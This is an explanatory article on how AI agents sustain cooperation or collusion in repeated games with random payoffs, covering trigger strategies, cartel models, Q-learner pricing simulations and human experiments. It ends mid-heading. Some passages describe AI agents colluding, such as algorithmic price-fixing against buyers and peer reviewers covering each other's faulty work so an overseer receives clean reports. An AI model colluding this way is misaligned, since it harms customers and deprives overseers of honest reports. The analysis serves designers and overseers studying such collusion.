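# Cooperation and collusion among AI agents in repeated games with random payoffs

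## Repeated games, random payoffs and the kinds of noise

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players face the same kind of choice repeatedly, so each can react to what the others did earlier. Economists have long used these games to study cartels. Researchers now also use them to study AI agents, which are programs that choose actions on somebody's behalf, because agents with different owners have begun to interact repeatedly.

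Suppose two companies each run an agent that writes software, and the agents test each other's code. Testing uses computing time, and even a careful test misses some faults. The first agent releases code that the second was supposed to have tested, and the code fails. The second agent may have skipped the work, or it may have tested carefully and been unlucky. If the first agent stops helping, it may end a useful arrangement over an accident, but if it carries on regardless, the second has little reason to do the work next time. This raises the questions of whether the agents can keep cooperating despite such accidents and whether people outside the pair should want them to.

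### One round and many

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (do the testing) or defect (skip it). The running example has these payoffs for the agent choosing the row:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a partner that cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner that defects. An agent that will play only once therefore does better by defecting, whatever it expects the other to do, and two such agents get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. These payoffs are averages, so a round of honest testing might catch nothing even though its expected payoff was 3.

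Repeating a game changes the players' incentives, because a choice in one round can affect how the partner behaves in later rounds. The single-round game that the agents repeat is called the stage game. *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 2006) points out that each player can reward or punish past behaviour only while rounds remain. If the players know which round is the last, its incentives are those of the one-off game, so both should defect whatever happened before. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. In the simplest theory, therefore, cooperation can last only if the game has no known end.

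The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round relative to this one. It can represent the agent's patience or the probability that the game continues for another round. In the second case, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

Now let both agents follow a trigger strategy, a rule that cooperates until a bad sign appears and then defects. In the harshest version, known as grim trigger, a single defection brings defection for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating with such a partner earns

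3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects takes 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With δ at 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. With δ at 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so cooperation collapses. The threat is also credible, because once both agents are defecting, an agent that went back to cooperating alone would earn 0 instead of 1.

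Both agents need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and they may not be equally patient. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives every agent its own private discount factor. The calculation also assumes that each agent sees a defection immediately, which Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, notes is a common assumption in this literature. If agents learn of a defection one round late, a defector collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ², and the threshold rises to about 0.71.

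Cooperation is possible above the threshold, but not guaranteed. Two grim-trigger players above it are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Two agents that always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, at every value of δ. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, good and bad.

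### Four places where chance comes in

So far nothing has been random. Chance can enter in four places, and using the word "noise" for most of them causes much confusion.

With changing stakes, chance sets how much a round is worth, and the agents see this before they act. The code might be a minor patch one week and a release for the largest customer the next. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, built the classic model of this for firms that quietly keep prices high. At the start of each period, the firms learn how strong demand is and then choose prices or quantities simultaneously. A firm's gain from undercutting the others depends on demand today, while its later loss depends on average future demand. In the running example, tripling a round's payoffs raises the gain from defecting on a cooperator from 2 to 6 but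 leaves the expected punishment unchanged. Cooperation breaks down here because the gain from defecting is temporarily larger, which both agents can foresee, and not because either has misread anything.

Payoff noise adds luck to each round's reward after the players act, without changing the average payoff of each outcome. Bereby-Meyer and Roth isolated this noise in a laboratory experiment. They showed all participants the same payoff table and paid some of them the listed number of cents, such as 10.5 each for mutual cooperation. The others got lottery tickets with the same expected value, so mutual cooperation gave each player a 10.5% chance of a dollar and paid nothing about nine times in ten. Everyone saw their partner's choice after each round.

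An agent that knows the average payoffs, cares only about them and can see its partner's actions should ignore the randomness. Every term in the derivation above is already an average, so the threshold stays at 0.5. Payoff noise interferes with learning when agents judge an action by the payoffs they have received from it, because a run of empty tickets looks like evidence against cooperating. Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that payoff noise substantially reduced people's ability to learn to cooperate in the repeated game.

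When an agent can't see its partner's action, it has to infer it from the result. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. The standard economic model is the cartel in Green and Porter (1982), *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, where a low market price may mean that a rival sold more than its share or only that demand was weak. The failed software release is another example if the first agent has no record of the tests. If code fails 10% of the time after proper testing and 80% of the time without it, and the second agent skips testing one time in twenty, then the probability that a given failure followed skipped testing is 0.04/0.135, or about 30%. Most failures therefore occur despite proper testing, but if the first agent never reacts to failures, the second can skip testing without being penalized.

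When actions are hidden, players cannot reliably detect cheating, and patience alone does not solve this problem. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) derives a two-part condition for competing firms: the discount factor must be above one threshold and the rate of monitoring errors below another. Hidden actions also force players to carry out punishments from time to time even when everyone has cooperated, whereas with perfect information punishment remains a threat that they never carry out.

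The last kind of noise is action errors, where the partner's action is visible but may not be the one the partner intended. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied people playing games in which noise sometimes changed their intended choices. In the software case, the second agent starts the tests but a server fault stops them, and the record correctly shows that no testing took place. If each agent errs in 5% of rounds, two grim-trigger players reach their first accidental defection after about ten rounds on average, and cooperation then ends. Tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, does somewhat better. After one error, the two players take turns defecting and average 2.5 a round instead of 3, until another error changes the pattern. The weak point here is the response, because players following a rule that would be sound without errors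 punish an accident and then keep the conflict going.

The kind of noise matters because a remedy for one kind can be useless or harmful for another. A reliable log of what the partner ran reveals its actions, leaving only the payoffs noisy. The log doesn't help with changing stakes, where the agents already see everything. Forgiveness helps when defections are often accidents, but under changing stakes it makes defecting in a high-stakes round even more tempting, because the defector faces less punishment afterwards. Real deployments will often mix several kinds of noise, so designers will have to weigh the remedies against one another.

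In all four cases, the agents may also not know the average payoffs to begin with. The people in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's experiment could see the payoff table on their screens, whereas an agent in a new market has only its own past rewards. If defecting on a cooperator gave an average payoff of 2 instead of 5, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, and agents could sustain mutual cooperation without threats. An agent that has seen only a few noisy rewards cannot easily tell which game it is playing. Kang analyses agents that see only their own random payoffs and proves that, under certain conditions on their beliefs and learning, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the result does not establish whether the agents will cooperate.

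### Three kinds of agent

How much any of this matters depends on how the agent makes its choices. Most of the research concerns three types.

A bandit learner chooses actions by the average reward each has earned, without modelling anyone else. Against a partner that cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + 4p, so defecting has the higher average for every p. A simple bandit learner keeps no separate record of the previous round, so it cannot carry out a trigger strategy.

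A Q-learner keeps a value for each action in each situation and counts later rewards as well as immediate ones. After every round it updates the entry for the action it took:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + δ × best value in the next situation),

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one round can move the estimate. If the situation is simply what both agents did last time, the running example needs only eight numbers: four situations with two actions each. That is enough to represent grim trigger or tit for tat, though having room for a strategy is no guarantee of learning it.

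A language-model agent instead receives a text describing the game and the history so far, and produces its next move as text. It can use that history to adapt to its partner without changing its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Kang treats such an agent as a sampler that draws one guess about the partner's strategy, with likelier guesses drawn more often, and then responds to that guess. Kang argues that this fits language models better than the textbook player who always computes the best reply.

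The role of the discount factor, δ, depends on the type of agent. The simple bandit learner has no discount factor. For a Q-learner, it is a setting the designer chooses. For a language-model agent, it may be only a sentence in the prompt about how long the interaction will last, and the model may disregard it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4, now an old model, did not respond to changes in the chance of another round. A threshold of 0.5 is much harder to apply to an agent without an explicit δ than to one that has it.

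### Cooperation and collusion

So far, cooperation has meant that agents choose actions that leave them jointly better off than if each had pursued its own immediate gain. Collusion is cooperation that works against a third party whose interests the agents were meant to serve or respect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It contrasts collusion with two failures to cooperate: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Writers disagree about whether collusion also requires conditions such as secrecy, intent or communication.

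The payoffs alone don't show whether a given case is cooperation or collusion. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the agents' joint payoff from 2 to 6, but the table doesn't show where the extra 4 comes from. When two agents test each other's code, it comes from working software, which also benefits their owners and customers. If the same agents are sellers, and "cooperate" means setting a high price while "defect" means cutting it, the buyers pay the extra 4. The agents might instead review each other's work for an overseer, the person or organisation responsible for the agents and for checking what they do. If "cooperate" then means passing over the other's mistakes, the overseer gets two clean reports on faulty work. In all three cases, the agents' payoffs could be 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the threshold would be 0.5.

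Much of the theory on how cooperation survives randomness is a theory of cartels. Green and Porter, like Rotemberg and Saloner, set out to explain how firms limit competition without a binding contract. A designer can use their conditions for sustaining cooperation to keep agents helping each other, while an overseer who wants to break up an arrangement can look for ways to make those conditions harder to meet.

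## Working out whether cooperation survives changing stakes

The gain from defecting depends on the stakes in the current round, but the expected punishment does not, so the temptation to defect is usually greatest in the rounds that are worth the most. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) used this in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* to work out how high colluding firms can keep prices when demand is strong. The same reasoning gives a condition for cooperation between the two agents in the running example.

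### The condition

T is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, and P is that for mutual defection. In the running example these are 5, 3 and 1. The stake, s, multiplies every payoff in the round. Both agents follow a trigger strategy, which means they defect forever after either one departs from the agreed pattern.

An agent that defects on a cooperating partner in a round with stake s receives sT instead of sR, a gain of s(T − R). It then loses R − P, times the stake, in each later round in which the two would have cooperated. Later rounds in which they would have defected anyway cost it nothing. Cooperation at stake s therefore holds if

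s(T − R) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (R − P) · E[s, counted only in rounds where the agents cooperate].

E is the average over all possible future rounds, with rounds in which the agents defect counted as zero. Multiplying by R − P turns the average stake into an average loss per round. The factor δ/(1 − δ) equals δ + δ² + δ³ + …, so multiplying by it adds up the losses over all later rounds, with less weight on distant ones. The condition must hold at every stake where the agents are meant to cooperate, and it does if it holds at the largest of these.

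In the running example, T − R and R − P are both 2, so they cancel. If the agents cooperate in every round, the largest stake at which cooperation survives is δ/(1 − δ) times the average stake. That is nine times the average when δ is 0.9, but only about 2.3 times when δ is 0.7. With a constant stake, δ must be at least 0.5, which is the familiar threshold.

The temptation to defect depends on the gap between T and R, which need not grow with the value of the round. Adding 10 to all four payoffs would make a round far more valuable but leave the gain from defecting at 2. Rotemberg and Saloner found a similar exception in their model. If firms choose quantities instead of prices, the temptation to cheat falls as demand rises for some forms of demand.

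### A rare large round

Now suppose that nine in ten rounds are ordinary, with a stake of 1, and the rest are large, with a stake of 4. For the two software agents, a large round might be the release for the biggest customer.

If the agents cooperate in every round, the average stake is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. The large round is the one to check:

4 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × 1.3, which gives δ ≥ 4/5.3, or about 0.755.

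If they cooperate only in ordinary rounds, the large rounds drop out of the average, which falls to 0.9. The agents now have to resist a stake of only 1:

1 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × 0.9, which gives δ ≥ 1/1.9, or about 0.526.

When δ is between 0.526 and 0.755, the agents can cooperate in ordinary rounds but not in large ones. At a δ of 0.7, for example, defecting in a large round gains an agent 8, but it would lose only about 6.1 if all future cooperation ended. Each agent can work this out about the other, so both defect in large rounds. Neither treats this as a betrayal, and they cooperate again in the next ordinary round.

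This arrangement substantially lowers the agents' payoffs, because large rounds are only a tenth of all rounds but account for about 31% of the stakes. The agents average 3.1 a round, compared with 3.9 if they always cooperated and 1.3 if they never did.

It also makes a good record misleading. An agent with a δ of 0.7 and one with a δ of 0.8 behave identically in every ordinary round and differ only in large ones. Twenty rounds in a row include no large one about 12% of the time, so an agent can easily build a long, spotless record that gives no evidence of how it will behave when the stakes are four times higher. More ordinary rounds would not provide that evidence. Anyone choosing an agent for an important job needs to know either how it acted in jobs of that size or how much weight it gives to the future.

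The thresholds move when large rounds become more or less common:

| Chance of a large round | δ needed to cooperate in every round | δ needed to cooperate in ordinary rounds only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.795 | 0.503 |
| 10% | 0.755 | 0.526 |
| 25% | 0.696 | 0.571 |
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.667 |
| 90% | 0.519 | 0.909 |

As large rounds become more common, full cooperation gets easier to sustain, because an agent that defects in one large round is punished by losing cooperation in more of the others. Cooperating only in ordinary rounds gets harder, since both agents would defect in a growing share of future rounds anyway.

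The two thresholds cross when large rounds make up three sevenths (about 43%) of the total. When large and ordinary rounds are equally likely, full cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.615, while partial cooperation requires at least 0.667. At a δ of 0.64, two agents can therefore cooperate in every round, but if they expect defection in the large rounds, they can't sustain cooperation in the ordinary ones either.

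Making the large rounds larger has a limited effect on cooperation, because future large rounds are part of what a defector gives up. If their probability stays at 10%, raising the stake from 4 to 10 raises the threshold for full cooperation from 0.755 to 0.840. At a stake of 100 the threshold is 0.902, and it never passes 0.909. Full cooperation is much harder to sustain when large rounds are both very large and very rare. With a stake of 100 and a probability of one in a thousand, the threshold is about 0.989.

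### Cooperating on part of a large job

Agents in the prisoner's dilemma have only two choices, but firms can pick any price. Rotemberg and Saloner showed that, in a strong boom, colluding firms usually do best by lowering their price just enough to make undercutting unprofitable. When firms set prices and have constant costs per unit, the agreed price rises with demand up to a cutoff, then falls as demand rises further, and can end up lower in a boom than in a slump.

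The software agents could do something similar if the release can be divided. With a δ of 0.7, they can sustain cooperation on about 68% of a large job, provided the payoffs divide in proportion. They could also spread the job over four rounds with a stake of 1 each, which would eliminate large rounds and lower the threshold back to 0.5.

Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can choose only between the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, and the competitive price. This version is closest to the prisoner's dilemma. Every firm knows that the monopoly price cannot hold in a boom, so each expects the others to compete and does the same. Because this restriction lowers the firms' profits in booms, they have less to lose from punishment and can collude over a smaller range of demand.

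The historical evidence for the model is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found that, from 1947 to 1981, each extra percentage point of growth in the American economy went with a fall of 0.5% to 1% in the real price of cement. They also looked at the railroad cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the largest rail shipments of wheat. Low prices attract traffic, so the large shipments could have caused the price wars or resulted from them. The length of time the competing lake route was closed is better evidence, because the railroads did not control it. The route was closed for 58 to 69 days in the price-war years, but also for 58 days in 1883, when the cartel held.

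*Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* tested the model on a wider set of manufacturing industries. In line with the theory, prices moved against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high profit margins. However, the largest price falls in concentrated industries gave little evidence of price wars in either booms or recessions.

### What Q-learners did

None of those firms used learning algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) simulated two Q-learners in a market based on Rotemberg and Saloner's model. They sold identical products and had no production costs. The learner with the lower price made all the sales, and they split the market if their prices were equal. At a price of p, buyers wanted 6 − p units in bad periods and 10 − p in good ones. Good and bad periods were equally likely, and both learners saw which kind of period it was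 before choosing one of eleven prices from 0 to 5. A monopolist would have charged 3 in bad periods and 5 in good ones, for profits of 9 and 25, so a good period was worth about 2.8 times as much as a bad one.

Each learner's inputs were current demand and both prices from the previous period, which made 242 possible situations. The learners began by choosing prices at random and gradually experimented less. A session ended when neither learner's best choices had changed for 100,000 periods, and sessions lasted about 2.3 million periods on average. Ye ran 1,000 sessions at each value of δ from 0.60 to 0.99.

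The most common patterns at a high and a medium δ were these:

| δ | Pattern | Share of sessions | Average price, bad periods | Average price, good periods | Share of monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Same price throughout | 48% | 2.64 | 2.64 | 81% |
| 0.96 | Higher in good periods | 29% | 2.13 | 2.98 | 69% |
| 0.76 | Lower in good periods | 50% | 2.12 | 1.06 | 40% |
| 0.76 | Same price throughout | 24% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 28% |

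The result at 0.76 looks much like the partial cooperation in the worked example. The learners kept prices fairly high when the stakes were low and competed hard when they were high. In almost every session with this pattern, both learners charged 0.5, the lowest price above zero, in some rounds of the good periods.

To test whether threats were holding prices up, Ye forced one learner to undercut. In the sessions at a δ of 0.96 with a constant price, the other learner responded with low prices, and after about seven or eight periods both jumped back to the old price. The smallest possible undercut was profitable in 17% of cases in bad periods and 31% in good ones. When demand never changed, the figures were 24% for bad demand and 21% for good demand. This is the effect that Rotemberg and Saloner described. Mixing the two kinds of period makes cheating less attractive in bad periods, because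 part of the punishment will fall in good ones, and more attractive in good periods, because part of it will fall in bad ones.

### How closely this matches the theory

The match is weaker than the table suggests, first because the theory and the learners show the reversal at different values of δ. In Ye's market, each learner's half of the monopoly profit is 4.5 in a bad period and 12.5 in a good one, or 8.5 on average. Slightly undercutting the other learner in a good period gains the other half, 12.5. Full collusion therefore requires 12.5 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × 8.5, so sufficiently clever players could charge the monopoly price in both kinds of period once δ reached about 0.595. Under the formula, prices are lower in good periods than in bad ones when δ is between 0.5 and about 0.58, but the Q-learners mostly showed this reversal between about 0.70 and 0.85. Allowing for the coarse price grid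 and a milder punishment, in which both learners charge 0.5 forever, raises the threshold for full collusion only to about 0.65. The learners needed far more patience than the theory requires, so a designer who relied on the formula would overestimate how well they cooperate.

The second difficulty is that the reversed pattern failed the undercutting test, because a learner that undercut usually came out ahead. In the theory, firms lower their boom prices until the threat of punishment is enough to deter cheating. These learners arrived at similar prices without an effective threat. Ye suggests that the pattern survives because its many price combinations spread the learners' experiments thinly, and because prices return to it quickly after a disturbance. Both explanations are conjectures, and the question remains open.

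At a high δ, the theory predicts higher prices in good periods, but the most common result was a constant price. Ye attributes this to the learners' memory, which included the last prices but not the last state of demand, so a single price for all conditions was the simplest pattern to learn. When Ye added the previous state of demand to their memory and slowed the decline in experimentation, prices were higher in good periods in 57% of sessions. With the same slower decline but the original memory, 88% of sessions ended with a constant price, and profits were 6.5% higher than with the expanded memory.

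The main patterns held up under several changes. Starting all the learners' estimates at zero gave a constant price in 59% of sessions at a δ of 0.96 and the reversed pattern in 45% at 0.76. At 0.96, constant-price sessions earned between 65% and 90% of the monopoly profit across a wide range of learning and experimentation rates. Changing the update rule had a larger effect. Ye's learners originally updated their estimates by averaging over good and bad periods, using the known odds of each. Ye also tried the more usual Q-learning rule, which uses the value of whichever situation occurs next. Under that rule, higher prices in good periods became the most common result at 0.96, as the theory predicts, and the reversed pattern rose to 66% of sessions at 0.76. The reversal is therefore more robust than the constant price, which depends heavily on how the learner is designed.

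Collusion also required both learners to see demand. When Ye let only one of them see it, that learner's low prices in good periods looked like defections to the other, and the resulting price wars left prices low in all conditions. Two agents could have the same problem if only one knew that a job was important, because the other would not expect a defection on that job and would treat it as a betrayal.

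### Where the condition stops applying

The condition assumes that each stake is drawn independently, but real stakes often come in runs, as in a busy season. Suppose large rounds still make up a tenth of the total, but each has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The threshold for full cooperation in the worked example then falls from 0.755 to about 0.68, because the punishment for defecting in a large round is likely to fall on other large rounds. If large rounds are instead followed by quiet ones, cooperation becomes harder.

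The threshold calculation also assumes that the agents know how likely each stake is. An agent that puts the chance of a large round at 1% when it is 10% will calculate a threshold of 0.795 instead of 0.755. If its δ is 0.77, it will defect in a round where it had good reason to cooperate. New agents are especially prone to this error because they may not have met a large round yet. Ye's learners avoided it because Ye gave them the correct odds.

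Permanent punishment is another strong assumption. Rotemberg and Saloner chose it because it is the largest credible threat and the firms never have to carry it out, but they conceded that it is less convincing when an industry's members change over time. If the agents resume cooperating after seven rounds of punishment, the threshold in the worked example rises from 0.755 to about 0.79.

Changing stakes make cooperation harder only if the agents also see the stake before they act. If they learn it afterwards, they treat every round as an average one, and the threshold for full cooperation returns to 0.5, as with payoff noise. Telling agents the stake in advance can therefore end cooperation they would otherwise have kept up. Ye found a similar effect among the Q-learners, which earned lower profits and left customers better off when they could see demand.

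That result depends on who controls the information. Ye assumed that an outside service told both sellers everything it knew about demand. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) instead lets the service choose what to reveal to maximise the sellers' joint profit. The service's best policy in this model is to report low states accurately and group the high ones together, so that sellers cannot tell when undercutting would be most profitable. Prices then vary less, and in some states they exceed the monopoly price. An overseer who wants to weaken collusion might therefore publish the stakes in full, while a designer who wants two agents to keep helping each other might prefer to withhold them.

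Finally, the condition assumes that each agent sees what the other did. When actions are hidden, knowing the stakes in advance does not prevent undeserved punishments.

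## Sustaining cooperation when agents cannot see each other's actions

Suppose the code from both software agents now goes out each week as a single product. Each agent is supposed to test half of it, and neither can see whether the other did. They learn only whether the release failed, which can happen even after careful testing.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter studied this problem among firms that choose how much to sell but see only the market price. In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price and hold back their sales while the market price stays above it. When the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then hold back again.

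In equilibrium, no firm sells more than its share. Every firm knows that the others have no reason to, so when the price falls below the trigger, they can all infer that weak demand was the cause. They still start a price war, for two reasons. A firm that held back while the others competed would only lose money. And if firms ignored low prices, selling too much would carry no risk, so the agreement would also fail in normal times.

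Green and Porter showed that repeated price wars can come from a cartel that is working as intended. Many economists had taken them as evidence that a cartel kept falling apart, and some had argued that regulators therefore had little to do. Green and Porter describe an industry in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, although nobody cheats. The figures roughly match Porter's estimates for the American railroad cartel of the 1880s, which Rotemberg and Saloner also used as evidence for their theory. Rotemberg and Saloner expect price wars when firms see that demand is high, whereas Green and Porter expect them after a fall in demand that the firms cannot see.

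### How much patience it takes

In the running example, a release fails with probability p if both agents cooperate and q if one defects. Both agents follow grim trigger, but a failed release now triggers the punishment because they cannot see a defection.

Let V be an agent's average payoff per round, with later rounds weighted by δ. An agent that cooperates gets 3 now. After that, it either carries on as before or, with probability p, gets 1 forever:

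V = (1 − δ) × 3 + δ × [(1 − p) × V + p × 1], which gives V = 1 + 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δp).

Defecting for one round gains 2 and raises the probability of punishment from p to q. Punishment costs the agent V − 1 per round from then on. Cooperation therefore holds if

2(1 − δ) ≤ δ(q − p)(V − 1), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p).

If failures never happened by accident and always followed a defection, p would be 0, q would be 1, and the threshold would be the usual 0.5. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.6, the threshold rises to about 0.714.

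If q is no more than twice p, the threshold is 1 or higher, so no δ below 1 makes the threat strong enough to sustain cooperation. For example, if releases fail 30% of the time when both agents test and 55% of the time when one does not, a failure is evidence of cheating, but the threat cannot deter even very patient agents.

Even when the threat works, it lowers the agents' payoffs. With a δ of 0.9, they average about 2.05 a round instead of 3, because an accidental failure ends their cooperation after ten rounds on average. With a δ of 0.99, the average falls to 1.18, because more patient agents give more weight to the long period of mutual defection that follows the first accident.

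### Shorter punishments

The agents can do better by defecting for a fixed number of rounds, L, and then starting again. The average payoff becomes

V = 1 + 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + p(δ − δ^(L+1))),

and the punishment deters defection if (q − 2p)(δ − δ^(L+1)) ≥ 1 − δ. With δ at 0.9, p at 0.1 and q at 0.6, the results are:

| Rounds of punishment | Deters defection? | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, but only just | – |
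| 4 | Yes | 2.53 |
| 10 | Yes | 2.26 |
| Permanent | Yes | 2.05 |

Four rounds is the shortest punishment that sustains cooperation, and it recovers about half of the payoff lost under permanent punishment. The agents still punish each other in two rounds out of seven, even though no one has defected.

Adjusting the length cannot remove this loss. A defection gains 2 and raises the chance of failure by 0.5, so an agent must lose at least the equivalent of 4 after each failure to make defecting unprofitable. Even when both agents cooperate, a tenth of rounds fail, so each agent loses at least 0.4 a round on average. If both agents lose the same amount after a failure, they cannot average more than 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 a round, however patient they are.

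Better evidence raises this limit, and reducing false alarms helps more than detecting more defections. Cutting the false-alarm probability p from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the limit to 2.82. Raising the detection probability q from 0.6 to 0.9 is a much larger change, but it raises the limit only to 2.75.

When bad results vary in severity, agents can choose which ones to punish. Punishing fewer results more harshly usually works better than punishing a wider range more mildly, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that the best symmetric version of Green and Porter's cartel can work with only two levels of output. Pearce later explained, in a passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that after each period the firms either restart their best arrangement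 or switch to their worst.

The software agents face the same choice if some failures are severe. Suppose severe failures occur 2% of the time when both agents test and 30% of the time when one does not. If the agents punish only severe failures, each punishment must last six rounds instead of four, but their average payoff rises from 2.53 to 2.84. They do better by ignoring weak evidence and responding firmly to strong evidence than by responding mildly to every failure.

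### Knowing whom to blame

The limit is 2.6 because a failed release does not show which agent skipped its tests. Punishment therefore has to lower both agents' payoffs, and no one gains what they lose.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) that players can avoid this waste when the evidence is better. Their theorem covers games in which everyone sees the same noisy results. Roughly, if each player's defection changes the odds of those results in a different way, the results can distinguish one player's defection from another's over time, even if no single result proves who defected. Sufficiently patient players can then get close to any feasible set of payoffs that gives each of them more than the others could force it down to.

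The combined release does not meet this condition, because it fails 60% of the time whichever agent skipped its tests. If failure reports showed which half was faulty, the suspected agent could cooperate for a while as the other defected. This would lower their joint payoff from 6 to 5 a round, whereas mutual defection lowers it to 2. With enough patience, the agents could make the remaining loss as small as they like.

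Like the ordinary folk theorem, this one guarantees only that such an arrangement exists, not that a given pair of agents will reach it.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when signals are private. Suppose each agent has its own customers and hears only their complaints. An agent that receives a complaint does not know whether its partner received one too. If it starts punishing, the partner may mistake this for an unprovoked attack and retaliate, and the two may then disagree about when the punishment is over. The firms in Green and Porter's model avoid this problem because they all see the same price, so they always know whether a price war is under way.

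Private signals also weaken the incentive to punish. An agent that is confident its partner cooperates will attribute a complaint to bad luck. If the signal is public, the agent punishes anyway because it expects its partner to defect at the same moment. With a private signal, it has no such expectation and would rather overlook the complaint. But if both agents overlook complaints, neither has a reason to test. Cooperation is still possible in some games with private signals, but it takes more complicated strategies than a trigger that both agents can see. A shared record of results is therefore useful to the agents even if it is no more accurate than their private ones.

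### Recovering from accidents

When the noise comes from action errors instead, tit for tat does poorly. After one accidental defection, the players take turns defecting until another error either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. If each player errs at the same constant rate, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes and averages 2.25, the same as if both chose by tossing coins. Rarer errors only delay this. With a 5% error rate, the probability that a player cooperates drops to 67% by the tenth round and 56% by the twentieth.

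Generous tit for tat forgives some defections at random. Let g be the probability that it cooperates after its partner defects. A deliberate defection gains 2, but with probability 1 − g it costs the defector 3 in the next round. Ignoring further errors, deterrence requires

2 ≤ δ × 3(1 − g).

At a δ of 0.9, an agent can forgive up to 26% of defections, or about 21% when each agent also errs in 5% of rounds. Forgiving 20% of them raises the long-run average payoff from 2.25 to 2.79.

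Win-stay lose-shift cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, both agents defect once and then return to cooperation. With 5% errors, the rule averages 2.78. In the running example, however, an agent gains by defecting on purpose at every δ below 1. It gets 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and then 3, so its total is the same but more of it comes early. Adding a second round of mutual defection removes this gain for δ above about 0.62. The rule also does badly against an agent that always defects, averaging 0.5 because it tries to cooperate every second round.

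### What people did

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how people deal with such errors. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and when it ended, the players moved on to new partners. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. A computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1/8, 1/16 or 0. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one.

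The experimenters measured two kinds of tolerance. Leniency means continuing to cooperate after the partner's first defection, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after punishing. The table gives the results from each session's last four games, when players had gained some experience:

| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
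| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

When the benefit was only 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds.

People were much more lenient when errors were possible, and many wrote afterwards that they had taken a first defection to be an error. But both kinds of tolerance were somewhat higher at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, which surprised the experimenters.

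Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people used by comparing the players' moves with 20 candidate strategies. In the noisy games that could support cooperation, the common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before responding. At an error rate of 1/8, the estimated share of win-stay lose-shift was zero, even when the benefit was 8 and the strategy was an equilibrium.

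Lenient strategies also did better when the benefit was high. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, a strategy that defects only after two defections in a row would have earned 29.7 units per game against the mix of strategies that people used. Tit for tat would have earned 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. When the benefit was 3, the order reversed and constant defection earned the most.

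Opponents can exploit lenient strategies. For example, an agent that defects every other round never triggers a rule that waits for two defections in a row. Hardly anyone in the experiment tried this, and the most profitable exploitative strategy that Fudenberg and colleagues tested would have earned only 0.2% more than the best cooperative one when the benefit was 8. A program that trains for millions of rounds may be more likely to find such a strategy than a student in a 90-minute session, so leniency may be less safe among learning agents than among people.

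### Q-learners that see only the price

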